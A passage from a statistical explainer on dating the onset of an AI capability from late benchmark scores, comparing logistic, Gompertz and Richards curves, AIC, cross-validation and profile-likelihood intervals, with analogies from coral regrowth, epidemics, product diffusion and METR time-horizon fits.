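The first and last rows also bound the length of the climb under fairly mild conditions. If the score never rose faster below 40% than it did at 40%, the climb took at least 1.4 years. If its relative growth was never slower than at 40%, the climb took at most 5.4 years. Sandberg and colleagues' damping factor always falls as the score rises, so all of their S-curves meet the second condition. If both conditions hold, the onset was between mid-2018 and mid-2022, whatever the curve's exact shape.

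The late scores can't confirm either condition. The gains between successive tests shrink from the start (15, 13, 10, 9 and 5 points), so the steepest part of the true curve may have come before the first test. In that case, the climb could have taken less than 1.4 years. The upper limit would be wrong if there had been a long plateau at a low score.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest scores, because the integral gives the most weight to scores where growth is slow. On the fitted logistic curve, 2.1 of the 3.7 years pass while the score is below 10%. If growth in that range was half as fast as the curve implies, the onset moves 2.1 years earlier, and if it was twice as fast, about one year later. The scores from 40% upward would be the same in both cases.

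### Why growth rate and starting level trade off

Even if the logistic curve is correct and the ceiling is 100%, we still have to estimate the growth rate and the level at the first test, and errors in one can offset errors in the other. Sharp and colleagues explain this with straight lines, where a steeper line has to start lower to pass through the same cloud of points.

On the log-odds scale, a line through the example scores can tilt around their average, which lies 1.25 years after the first test at log-odds of 1.03. Tilting it a little changes the fitted scores only slightly, but it moves the onset by many months:

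| Growth rate per year | Fitted first score | Fitted last score | Onset before first test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 44% | 91% | 4.4 years |
| 1.13 | 40% | 92% | 3.7 years |
| 1.30 | 35% | 93% | 3.1 years |

With standard errors of about 5 points on the first score and 3 on the last, the observed scores of 40% and 92% would be consistent with any of the three lines. Yet the onset dates in the top and bottom rows are nearly 16 months apart.

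The midpoint is much more stable than the onset. Measured from the first test, the tilted lines reach 50% at 1.25 − 1.03/r years and 1% at 1.25 − 5.62/r years. Changing r from 1.00 to 1.30 moves the midpoint by less than three months. It moves the onset more than five times as far, because the 1% level is more than five times as far from the pivot on the log-odds scale.

Scores from different parts of the curve also differ in how well they determine the growth rate. The standard errors below assume 100 questions per test, independent errors and a ceiling known to be 100%:

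| Scores used | Growth rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| First three (40%, 55%, 68%) | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| Last three (78%, 87%, 92%) | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| Last two (87%, 92%) | 1.08 | 0.95 |

The first three scores and the last three each span one year, but the last three give a less precise growth rate because a one-point chance error changes the log-odds more near the ceiling than near the middle. The last two scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no growth to growth more than twice as fast as the best estimate.

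### A test with coral regrowth

Sharp and colleagues show how a series can start too late even when the curve and its ceiling are both known. Their example is hard corals growing back after a disturbance such as a cyclone or a bleaching event. The original data are 11 years of measurements of the percentage of area covered by coral on a reef near Lady Musgrave Island, on Australia's Great Barrier Reef.

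An earlier study, *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models*, used data on coral regrowth to examine which parameters of such curves can be estimated. Sharp and colleagues took their logistic values from the literature: a growth rate r of 0.9131 per year, an initial cover C(0) of 0.7237% and a ceiling K of 79.74%. The scatter around the curve had a standard deviation of 2.301 percentage points. *Parameter Estimation for Differential Equation Models Using Generalized Profiling* (2026) later fitted the same model to the reef data with a different method and got very similar estimates. The choice of fitting method seems to matter little when the data cover the whole curve.

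Sharp and colleagues then generated artificial measurements, treating these values as the truth. Each design divided 30 observations equally among its dates, which were chosen from 2.74, 6.84 and 10.95 years. They fixed the ceiling and the noise level in the fit and estimated only r and C(0). For each design they looked for a 95% confidence region, the set of pairs of r and C(0) that are reasonably compatible with the data.

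| Dates observed | 95% region for r and C(0) |
| --- | --- |
| Early and middle | Closed, and tighter than with all three dates |
| Early, middle and late | Closed |
| Middle and late | Not closed |

If the region doesn't close, at least one parameter has no limit in some direction. Thirty observations made r and C(0) practically identifiable when some came from early in the regrowth, but not when they all came from the middle and late dates. Moving observations from the early and middle dates to the late one also made the estimate worse, even though the series then covered a longer period.

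"Middle" is slightly misleading because it refers to the calendar. According to the logistic formula, the true coral cover was about 10% of its ceiling on the early date, 83% on the middle date and 99.5% on the late date, so the middle-and-late design begins when regrowth is mostly over.

The late observations helped so little because they were noisy. The average of 15 observations has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, while the true cover on the late date was only 0.4 points below the ceiling. These data can't show whether a reef is just finishing its regrowth or finished years earlier. They rule out very slow growth, though, because a slowly growing reef would still be visibly below the ceiling.

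That leaves only the middle date to determine two unknowns, which isn't enough. If both averages fell exactly on the true curve, the 95% region would include every growth rate above roughly 0.5 per year. As the assumed rate rises, the initial cover needed to fit the data shrinks toward zero. Coral could therefore have first covered 1% of the area at any time from about four years before the start of the record to just before the middle date. On the true curve, it reached 1% about four months after the start.

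The invented benchmark is in a better position because its first score is at 40% of the ceiling and three of its six scores are below 70%. If growth is logistic and the ceiling is known, the six scores do limit the range of possible growth rates, so the coral result does not prove that every late series fails. A benchmark whose first score is above 80% would be much closer to the middle-and-late coral design. OpenTWBench, the Taiwanese benchmark on which one launch model scored 74.6%, comes fairly close.

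### The same problem in forecasting

Forecasters usually have the early half of the curve and want to know where growth will stop. Sandberg and colleagues argue that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate and little about the ceiling, while the reverse is true of late data. They cite an analysis by Daly and colleagues, which found that a growth curve is at first sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and that this reverses as the curve passes its steepest point. Information about the growth rate is lost gradually, though. The last three scores in the invented series all lie well beyond the midpoint, and they still give a rough growth rate when the ceiling is known.

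*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* analyses 22 simulated measurements from the first five days of growth of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells grown in a laboratory. Without later data, these measurements set a minimum for the final size, because a spheroid must end up larger than the sizes already measured, but no maximum. Similarly, the middle-and-late coral data set a minimum for the growth rate but no maximum.

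A growth rate can still be unreliable when the fitted curve runs close to the scores. *Quantifying biological heterogeneity in nano-engineered particle–cell interaction experiments* shows why, using simulations of tiny particles that attach to cells until each cell reaches its capacity. The resulting curve levels off but is not logistic. The researchers kept the measurement times fixed and varied how fast the particles attached.

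When attachment was slow, all the measurements came from the initial rise, so the data determined only the rate. Fast attachment put all the measurements near capacity, which left the rate uncertain but determined the capacity. At an intermediate speed, the data determined both. The fitted models closely reproduced the simulated measurements in all three cases, even when the rate or the capacity was practically unknown. Small samples did not cause this uncertainty, since the simulations imitated experiments that record 20,000 cells at each time point.

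*Think before you fit* (2025), an introduction to identifiability for biologists, warns that poorly determined parameters can undermine predictions beyond the data used for fitting. An estimated onset date is such a prediction because it falls before the first benchmark score.

Sandberg and colleagues write that "backcasting" can be very accurate and that nobody should expect the same confidence from a forecast. They define backcasting as fitting a curve to an existing dataset, though elsewhere the word often means estimating earlier values from later ones. Their remark therefore doesn't imply that dating an onset is easier than forecasting. Drawing a logistic curve through the six scores is backcasting in their sense, but extending it 3.7 years before the first test presents the difficulty they associate with forecasting, because an entire stretch of the curve is missing from the data.

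## How the assumed curve and ceiling change the estimated date

The estimate of 3.7 years between onset and the first test assumes a logistic curve and a ceiling of 100%. Lowering the ceiling to 95% moves the estimated onset almost 11 months later, and switching to another common S-curve moves it about two years later. We can't tell from the six invented scores which curve or ceiling is right.

### Three families of S-curve

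These curves differ most in relative growth (the speed of growth divided by the current score) at low scores. For a logistic curve, relative growth approaches the constant r as the score goes to zero.

A Gompertz curve has the formula

p(t) = L · exp(−b · exp(−kt)),

where b shifts the curve in time and k sets its speed. Its relative growth is k · ln(L/p), which has no upper limit as the score falls. With a ceiling of 100% and k = 0.96 per year, relative growth is 0.9 per year at a score of 40%, 2.2 at 10% and 4.4 at 1%. A capability on this curve gets through the lowest scores very quickly, so the estimated onset is late.

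A Richards curve adds a shape parameter, β:

p′ = r · p · (1 − (p/L)^β).

Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve, and shrinking β toward zero gives the Gompertz. A very large β gives exponential growth that stops at the ceiling, as Porthiyas and colleagues point out. The shape parameter β also sets the height at which the curve is steepest. According to the forestry study *Relationship between Modelling Accuracy and Inflection Point Attributes of Several Equations*, this height is fixed at 50% of the ceiling for a logistic curve and about 37% for a Gompertz.

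A relative growth rate that rises without limit near zero may be unrealistic. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* found no sign of it in the tumour spheroids it studied, so it also used a "bounded" Gompertz curve. This curve grows exponentially until it reaches 37% of its ceiling, then follows the ordinary Gompertz curve.

There is some reason to start with a logistic curve for AI benchmarks, since Ho and colleagues' equation produces one if general capability rises steadily. But they chose the logistic function when they wrote the equation, so the equation isn't independent evidence that scores follow that curve.

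The rate constants of different curve families are not directly comparable. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) rewrites the Gompertz formula so that its constant measures relative growth, which the constant in many older versions does not. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) fits three curves to the same Lady Musgrave reef data and reports growth timescales of 712 days with a Gompertz curve, 400 with a logistic curve and 259 with a Richards curve.

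### Refitting the invented series

Each of these curves becomes a straight line after a suitable transformation, so ordinary least squares can fit it. For a logistic curve with ceiling L the transformed score is ln(p/(L − p)), and for a Gompertz curve it is −ln(−ln(p/L)). The six scores then give three lines:

- Logistic, 100% ceiling: −0.39 + 1.13 · t
- Logistic, 95% ceiling: −0.45 + 1.46 · t
- Gompertz, 100% ceiling: 0.03 + 0.96 · t

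To find the onset, we transform 1% in the same way and solve for t. The table shows the scores each curve implies, next to the standard error of a 100-question test.

| Years since first test | Observed score | Standard error (points) | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Logistic, 95% ceiling | Gompertz, 100% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 5 | 40% | 37% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5 | 54% | 54% | 55% |
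| 1 | 68% | 5 | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 4 | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| 2 | 87% | 3 | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 3 | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| **Onset before first test** | | | **3.7 years** | **2.8 years** | **1.6 years** |

Every fitted score lies within one standard error of the observed one. The onset dates are mid-April 2020, March 2021 and May 2022.

The assumed ceiling changes how much progress the late scores represent. A score of 92% is eight points short of a 100% ceiling but only three points short of a 95% ceiling. With the lower ceiling, the models have moved further along the curve in the same two and a half years, so growth must be faster and the estimated onset more recent.

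Scores close to the ceiling also strongly influence an unweighted fit. If the last model had answered 93 questions correctly instead of 92, its transformed score would have risen by 0.4 with a 95% ceiling, but only 0.14 with a 100% ceiling. A maximum-likelihood fit gives such scores less weight. With this fit, the estimated onset for the 95% ceiling is 3.1 years instead of 2.8, and the other two estimates (3.7 and 1.7 years) hardly change.

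Richards curves can put the estimated onset later or earlier than the logistic does, depending on the shape parameter β. The onset is 2.6 years before the first test with β at 0.5, and 5.7 years before it with β at 2. Both curves stay within two points of all six scores.

The bounded and ordinary Gompertz curves give identical fits to the data but different onset dates. The two curves are the same above 37%, and all six fitted scores lie above that level. The estimated onset is 3.8 years before the first test with the bounded curve and 1.6 years before it with the ordinary one.

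### What AIC and cross-validation measure

Analysts often choose between curves with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(highest likelihood).

Lower AIC values are better. A curve with more parameters can usually fit the data more closely because it is more flexible, so the first term penalises the extra parameters. AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict scores from new tests of the same models on the same dates, not how well it would predict a score from 2021.

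The three curves in the table, fitted by maximum likelihood, have AIC values within about half a point of one another, and analysts usually ignore differences below 2. If progress had followed the logistic curve exactly, each test would need roughly 3,500 questions to separate that curve from the Gompertz by 10 AIC points, which most would accept as strong evidence.

AIC works when the data cover the range where the curves differ. *Parameter estimation and model selection for stochastic differential equations for biological growth* (2023) tested it on simulated data from known curves and found it very effective. When the true curve was a Gompertz, the AIC was −919 for a Gompertz fit and −283 for a logistic fit. But in the invented series, the curves differ mostly below the first score.

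Cross-validation tests prediction more directly. The analyst hides part of the data, fits the curve to the rest, and checks its predictions against the hidden part, repeating this with a different part each time. Nguyen and Fithian did this with METR's 79 families of related tasks, which they split into five groups. Their new curves predicted the hidden tasks better than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. But the hidden tasks came from the same collection as the others, where the longest tasks take humans about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the same relationship. Their fit also doesn't use release dates, so its success can't show whether progress over time was exponential.

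Hiding the earliest scores is a better test of a curve used to date an onset than hiding a random selection. In the invented series, we can hide the scores of 40% and 55%, refit each curve to the other four and predict the first score. The logistic with a 100% ceiling predicts 40%, the Gompertz 33% and the logistic with a 95% ceiling 28%. These predictions are much further apart than the fitted scores in the table, and the observed 40% favours the first curve. However, each prediction has a standard error of 10 points or more, so the result rules out none of them. Passing this test would also only show that a curve can extrapolate from 68% down to 40%, not down to 1%.

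### Fits to real benchmark series

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier series of five well-known benchmarks and used AIC to choose among them. The logistic and Gompertz curves each had four parameters, and each series had seven to ten points.

| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Fitted ceiling of the best curve |
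| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The logistic and the Gompertz are never more than 1.3 points apart. On GPQA Diamond, an S-curve has a clearly better AIC than a line, so the series shows a bend, but the two S-curves' AICs differ by only 0.1. In the invented series, switching between the two S-curves moved the estimated onset by two years.

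The ceilings also need caution, since HumanEval's 104% is impossible. The result for MATH is odd because a four-parameter logistic can come very close to a straight line, so its two extra parameters should put it about 4 points behind the line, not 7.5. The fitting procedure may have restricted the logistic curve or missed its best fit. Krakauer warns that the small sample makes rigorous statistical conclusions provisional.

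The same problem arises with METR's time horizons, even though their scale has no ceiling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted METR's task results with four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means exponentially growing horizons), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The four fits scored within about 6 points of one another in a form of cross-validation that predicts each data point from all the others, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate.

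The curves diverge quickly outside the range of the data. The table gives the average estimated date on which models reach a 50% time horizon of one month and 125 years.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

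Even excluding the curve that levels off, the gap grows from 10 months to 31 months as the threshold moves further from the data. For a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, the estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A commenter objected that METR had measurements going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four shapes would probably fit those early results badly. The author added the early results, and the four shapes' scores still differed by only about 3 points. But with the older models included, the trend has a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

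Extrapolating backward across such a kink at a single rate can put the estimated date off by months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Suppose we knew only GPT-5's horizon and wanted to date the 4-minute level. If we halve the horizon every 4.3 months, the pace that the reanalysis found for its straight-line model, we reach 4 minutes in August 2023, about five months too late. If we halve it every seven months, METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019, we reach 4 minutes in May 2022, about ten months too early.

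### A turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, using the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. The curve's turning point, where growth stops accelerating, falls on 6 June 2025. METR's researchers had also tried a sigmoid, but its turning point was far in the future. The same kind of curve can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether progress is slowing.

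The paper said its aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not "to establish a rigorous forecast", and it considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Its curve had a lower mean squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but it noted that this comparison was unfair because METR had fitted logarithms. It also measured both errors on the same data it had used for fitting.

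Later measurements count against the June 2025 turning point. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so a curve that turns in June 2025 and passes near GPT-5's 3 hours in August must have a ceiling below about 6 hours. Lee reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This evidence is weaker than the 12-hour estimate suggests, because the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also changed its task suite between the two estimates, and METR (2026) reports that this change alone raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%.

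In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, although models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment. The June 2025 turning point now looks wrong, at least for software tasks that a program can check.

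Sandberg and colleagues described this kind of error in 2021. Fitted S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present, whether or not growth is about to slow. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point moved later with each new forecast until the real turning point arrived. The newest model in Ge and colleagues' data came out in November 2025, only five months after their estimated turning point.

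The fit is also a poor guide to the early part of the curve. A mean squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes. That is tiny for a model with a horizon of several hours but longer than GPT-4's horizon. The curve could therefore be wrong about every early model with almost no effect on its overall error. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons would be a better way to date the first success on one-minute tasks, and fitting the individual successes and failures would be better still.

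### Bias when the ceiling is unknown

The ceiling can be estimated from the scores instead of assumed, though this may not be safer. Marketing researchers have studied this approach for decades with the Bass model, an S-curve for the spread of new products. Its parameters are the eventual number of buyers (the ceiling), an innovation rate for people who buy independently, and an imitation rate for people who follow earlier buyers. If the innovation rate is zero, the curve is logistic and the imitation rate is its growth rate.

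In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that the estimated ceiling often lies close to the last observation. As they added later data for 12 real innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimated imitation rate fell by about 10% for every 10% rise in the number of buyers so far.

The estimates drifted by similar amounts in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, so a poor choice of curve was not enough to explain the drift. With realistic marketing data, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the estimated imitation rate 30% too high. The bias grew with more noise, fewer data points and a larger gap between the last observation and the true ceiling.

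Both errors would make an estimated onset too recent. In the invented series, lowering the ceiling by 5 points raised the growth rate by 29% and made the estimated onset almost 11 months later. Product sales are an imperfect comparison for benchmarks because sales records usually include the beginning and lack the end. A benchmark series that starts late but already approaches its ceiling should have less of this bias. A series that runs only from 40% to 65% lacks both ends of the curve, so its estimated ceiling could be badly wrong.

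The direction of the drift also depends on the true curve. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee fitted the Bass model to data with different amounts of skew. When the data had a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell and the estimated imitation rate rose as more observations were added. Both trends reversed when the data were skewed the other way. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction without knowing the skew, and can see only part of that skew in a series that lacks its lower half.

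More flexible curves did not solve the problem. The drift grew when Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to correct possible errors in the model. Bemmaor and Lee's more flexible curve predicted real sales one period ahead more accurately than the Bass model did, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods ahead. In the invented series, where tests are half a year apart, the estimated onset is three to eleven test intervals before the first score, depending on the curve.

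A recent outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, shows how extra flexibility can change a curve's estimated ceiling. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* compared four curves on 21 case totals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and ranked the Gompertz curve first. The Richards curve's shape parameter stopped at 0.01, the lowest value allowed, which made it practically a Gompertz curve. When the researchers removed that limit, the Richards curve fit the data more closely, but its ceiling rose to more than 24,000 cases. They concluded that the data could not determine the epidemic's final size, and warned that the ranking did not show which curve would forecast well.

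### Reporting the date

Since the data can't choose the curve, an estimate should give the onset under several curves, with the ceiling stated for each. For the invented series, the result would look like this:

| Curve | Ceiling | 1% crossing, years before first test | 10% crossing, years before first test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gompertz | 100% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Richards, β = 0.5 | 100% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
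| Logistic | 95% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Logistic | 100% | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Bounded Gompertz | 100% | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Richards, β = 2 | 100% | 5.7 | 2.3 |

The estimated dates for the 1% threshold span about four years, while those for the 10% threshold span less than a year and a half, so the 10% threshold is better to report if it answers the practical question. Each range covers only the curves that someone thought to include and leaves out chance errors in the scores, so it is not a confidence interval.

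Averaging the dates across the rows would hide how much they depend on the assumed curve. Some analysts weight each curve by its AIC, but here the weights would be nearly equal, so the average would mostly depend on which curves were included. Adding a second curve similar to the Gompertz would make the average date later without any new evidence.

The ceiling is easier to justify than the curve, because people can inspect the questions. The best model in the invented series failed eight of them. A reviewer can check whether each of the eight is clearly worded, has a correct answer in the key, and can be solved within the test's limits on time and tools. If five are faulty, a ceiling of 95% is reasonable. If all eight are sound, a ceiling below 100% is not justified, even if it fits the scores slightly better.

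If the models' original answers are still available, removing the faulty questions and regrading every model on the rest is better than estimating the ceiling from the curve. All the scores then come from the same valid questions, with a ceiling of 100%.

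## Using profile likelihood to find the range of possible dates

Even if the curve and the ceiling are right, chance errors in the scores leave a range of possible onset dates. Profile likelihood is a standard way to find that range, and it also shows when the range has no limit on one side. For the invented series of six scores, with a logistic curve and a ceiling fixed at 100%, it gives a 95% interval from 5.0 to 2.85 years before the first test.

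### Likelihood

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. The probability of getting exactly 40 right is 8.1% if its true success rate is 40%, and 1.1% if the true rate is 50%. These probabilities are the likelihoods of the two rates, so the 40% rate has about 7.5 times the likelihood of the 50% rate. This doesn't make the 40% rate 7.5 times as probable, because the probability of a rate also depends on what we knew before the test.

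As before, a curve's likelihood multiplies together one such probability for each test. Analysts usually work with its logarithm, which, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve, is

ℓ = Σ [kᵢ · ln pᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) · ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where kᵢ is the number of correct answers on test i, nᵢ the number of questions and pᵢ the rate the curve predicts. A ratio of 7.5 between two likelihoods is a difference of 2.0 between their logarithms.

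This formula assumes binomial errors, so it keeps every predicted benchmark score between 0 and 100% and calculates the size of the chance errors from the number of questions. Many modellers instead assume normally distributed errors of constant size. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson, 2024) shows that this assumption can lead to poor estimates and physically impossible predictions.

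### Profiling the onset date

The usual logistic formula contains the midpoint m, but we want an interval for the onset date. We can rewrite the curve so that the onset date τ is one of its parameters:

p(t) = L / (1 + ((L − c)/c) · exp(−r(t − τ))).

At t = τ the exponential equals 1 and the score equals the threshold c, here 1%. The curve is the same as before, with τ in place of m. The profile then takes five steps:

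1. Find the values of τ, r and any other unknown parameters that give the highest log-likelihood.
2. Choose a grid of onset dates on both sides of the best one.
3. Fix τ at each date in turn and re-estimate everything else.
4. Record how far the best log-likelihood at that date falls below the overall maximum.
5. Keep the dates where the drop is at most 1.92. They form the 95% interval.

With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the growth rate is the only thing to re-estimate:

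| Onset before first test | Best growth rate per year | Fitted first score | Fitted last score | Drop in log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 years | 0.77 | 50% | 87% | 4.5 |
| 5.0 years | 0.89 | 47% | 89% | 1.9 |
| 4.0 years | 1.07 | 42% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 3.7 years | 1.13 | 40% | 92% | 0 |
| 3.0 years | 1.33 | 35% | 94% | 1.2 |
| 2.5 years | 1.52 | 31% | 95% | 4.4 |

An onset six years before the first test requires such slow growth that the fitted curve starts above the observed first score of 40% and ends below the observed last score of 92%. On a finer grid, the interval runs from 5.0 to 2.85 years before the first test, or from early January 2019 to late February 2021.

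Step 3 is essential because most of the uncertainty about the date comes from not knowing the growth rate. If we kept the growth rate at 1.13 while moving the date, the interval would run only from about 3.9 to 3.5 years, which would be right if we knew the growth rate exactly.

Profiling the midpoint in the same way gives an interval about five months wide, compared with 26 months for the 1% crossing. The interval for the 10% crossing is between these in width, running from about 2.3 to 1.1 years before the first test.

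*Computationally efficient framework for diagnosing, understanding and predicting biphasic population growth* (Murphy, Maclaren and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a similar problem, estimating when coral on a storm-damaged reef began to regrow. The model keeps coral cover constant until an unknown day T, after which cover follows a logistic curve. The researchers used 40 grid points on each side of the best estimate and started each new fit from the results at neighbouring points, which makes the optimiser less likely to miss the best fit.

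For Broomfield Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, their 99.9% interval for T ran from day 0 to day 1,220, so regrowth could have begun immediately or more than three years into the record. The interval for the growth rate was also wide, from 0.003 to 0.016 per day. The researchers had measurements from the beginning of the record, which a late benchmark series lacks.

*Confidence intervals by constrained optimization* (Borisov and Metelkin, 2020) describes a method that works without a grid, searching directly for the smallest and largest parameter values whose likelihood stays within the threshold. This is faster, but it doesn't produce the plot, whose shape is often informative.

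### Where 1.92 comes from

The model with a fixed onset date is a special case of the full model, with one fewer free parameter. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* describes how theorems by Wilks and Wald extended likelihood-ratio tests to nested models like these, where both versions still have unknown parameters.

Because of chance errors, some other date will usually fit a little better than the true onset date, so the log-likelihood at the true date will be somewhat below the maximum. According to Wilks's theorem, when there is enough data, twice this drop follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. A standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95% probability, so its square is below 3.84 with the same probability. The drop itself is therefore below half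 of 3.84, or 1.92, with 95% probability.

The permitted drop is 3.32 for a 99% interval and 5.41 for a 99.9% interval. If the model is correct, the procedure for a 95% interval would produce a range containing the true date in about 95% of repetitions.

Tönsing, Steiert and colleagues (2023) list the theorem's conditions in *Likelihood-ratio test statistic for the finite-sample case*: there must be many data points, the parameters must be identifiable, and their true values must not lie at the edge of the permitted range. To see how much the first condition matters, they simulated new data from 19 published biological models and compared the resulting likelihood ratios with the chi-squared distribution. They concluded that small datasets need corrections because the standard threshold can produce intervals that are too narrow.

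For example, suppose we fit a straight line to six log-odds and estimate the size of the chance errors from their scatter around the line. If the errors are normal and equally large, the correct threshold is about 3.2. Using 1.92 would give a "95%" interval that contains the true onset date only about 87% of the time.

The binomial fit avoids this problem because the number of questions determines the size of the errors. But it assumes that the questions provide independent evidence, and related questions may not. If the 100 questions gave only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, the interval in the example would widen to between 5.7 and 2.6 years.

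Statisticians have developed corrections for small samples, but they can be hard to apply. The Bartlett correction rescales the likelihood ratio to bring it closer to a chi-squared distribution, but Tönsing and colleagues know of no method for calculating the scaling factor for nonlinear differential-equation models. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* uses modified versions of the signed square root of the likelihood ratio, which is only approximately normal without modification.

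Simulation is easier for a benchmark series. An analyst can fix the onset at the date being tested, generate thousands of artificial series from the best-fitting curve with that onset, and compute the profile likelihood for each one. The 95th percentile of the resulting drops in log-likelihood then replaces the standard cutoff of 1.92.

### Reading the shape of a profile

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, distinguish three shapes of profile likelihood. If the log-likelihood falls below the threshold on both sides of its peak, the interval has two ends. If it levels off above the threshold on one side, there is a best estimate but no limit in that direction. If the profile is completely flat, the data contain no information about the parameter.

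The six-score series produces the first shape. We can see the second by removing scores and repeating the analysis. *A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability* (2020) runs a similar exercise for an epidemic model, with data that stop before, at or after the peak.

If only the last two scores, 87% and 92%, were available, the best estimate would barely change, at 4.0 years before the original first test. But the range would have no earliest date, because the log-likelihood never falls more than 0.67 below its peak for earlier onsets. As the assumed onset moves back, the growth rate approaches zero and both fitted scores approach 89.5%, which is still plausible given the observed scores on two 100-question tests. The latest date would be mid-December 2023, since a later onset would need growth too fast to match the two scores.

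If the ceiling is also unknown, the late limit disappears. A capability that jumped from nothing to a ceiling of 89.5% the day before the first of these two tests would fit equally well. With three scores (78%, 87% and 92%) and a ceiling of 100%, the profile closes, but the interval extends more than a decade before the original first test and so may be too wide to be useful.

If growth below 40% could take any form, the onset date would be structurally unidentifiable and its profile would be completely flat.

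The plot can mislead if the grid is too short, because a profile that looks flat over five years might fall below the threshold after ten. No search can cover every possible date, so Borisov and Metelkin recommend stating the search range and calling a parameter "practically identifiable within the bounds" only if its whole interval lies inside that range. A benchmark study might report "no earliest date found, searching back to 2015".

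### Two published examples

Borisov and Metelkin give several one-sided intervals for a model of cancer treatment with the drug taxol. The model has five unknown parameters, and earlier work had shown that perfect data would determine all of them. They searched for each between 0.001 and 1,000:

| Parameter | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a0 | 6.76 | 17.3 |
| ka | 4.99 | 10.73 |
| r0 | none found | 0.4 |
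| d0 | 0.19 | none found |
| kd | 50.51 | none found |

The real measurements gave both a lower and an upper limit for only two of the five parameters. For kd, they excluded values below about 50 but could not distinguish 100 from 1,000.

The problem was worse in a study of dengue fever. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (Kao and Eisenberg, 2018) fitted six parameters to weekly case counts from a 2010 outbreak in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. All six profiles were so shallow that their intervals had no limit in at least one direction. Two sets of parameters with mosquito-to-human transmission rates of 14.15 and 38.10 produced almost the same epidemic curve.

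Some results were still reliable. The basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections caused by one case in a fully susceptible population, was 1.30 with the first set and 1.33 with the second. But when Kao and Eisenberg simulated removing 10% of mosquito larvae every day, one version of the outbreak shrank only slightly while the other died out early, even though the two had looked the same in the case counts.

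### Changing the ceiling or the curve

So far we have fixed the ceiling at 100%. If we let it take any value up to 100%, the interval widens to between 5.0 and 2.2 years before the first test. It widens only on the late side, because a lower ceiling allows faster growth. At the late end, the best-fitting ceiling is about 90%.

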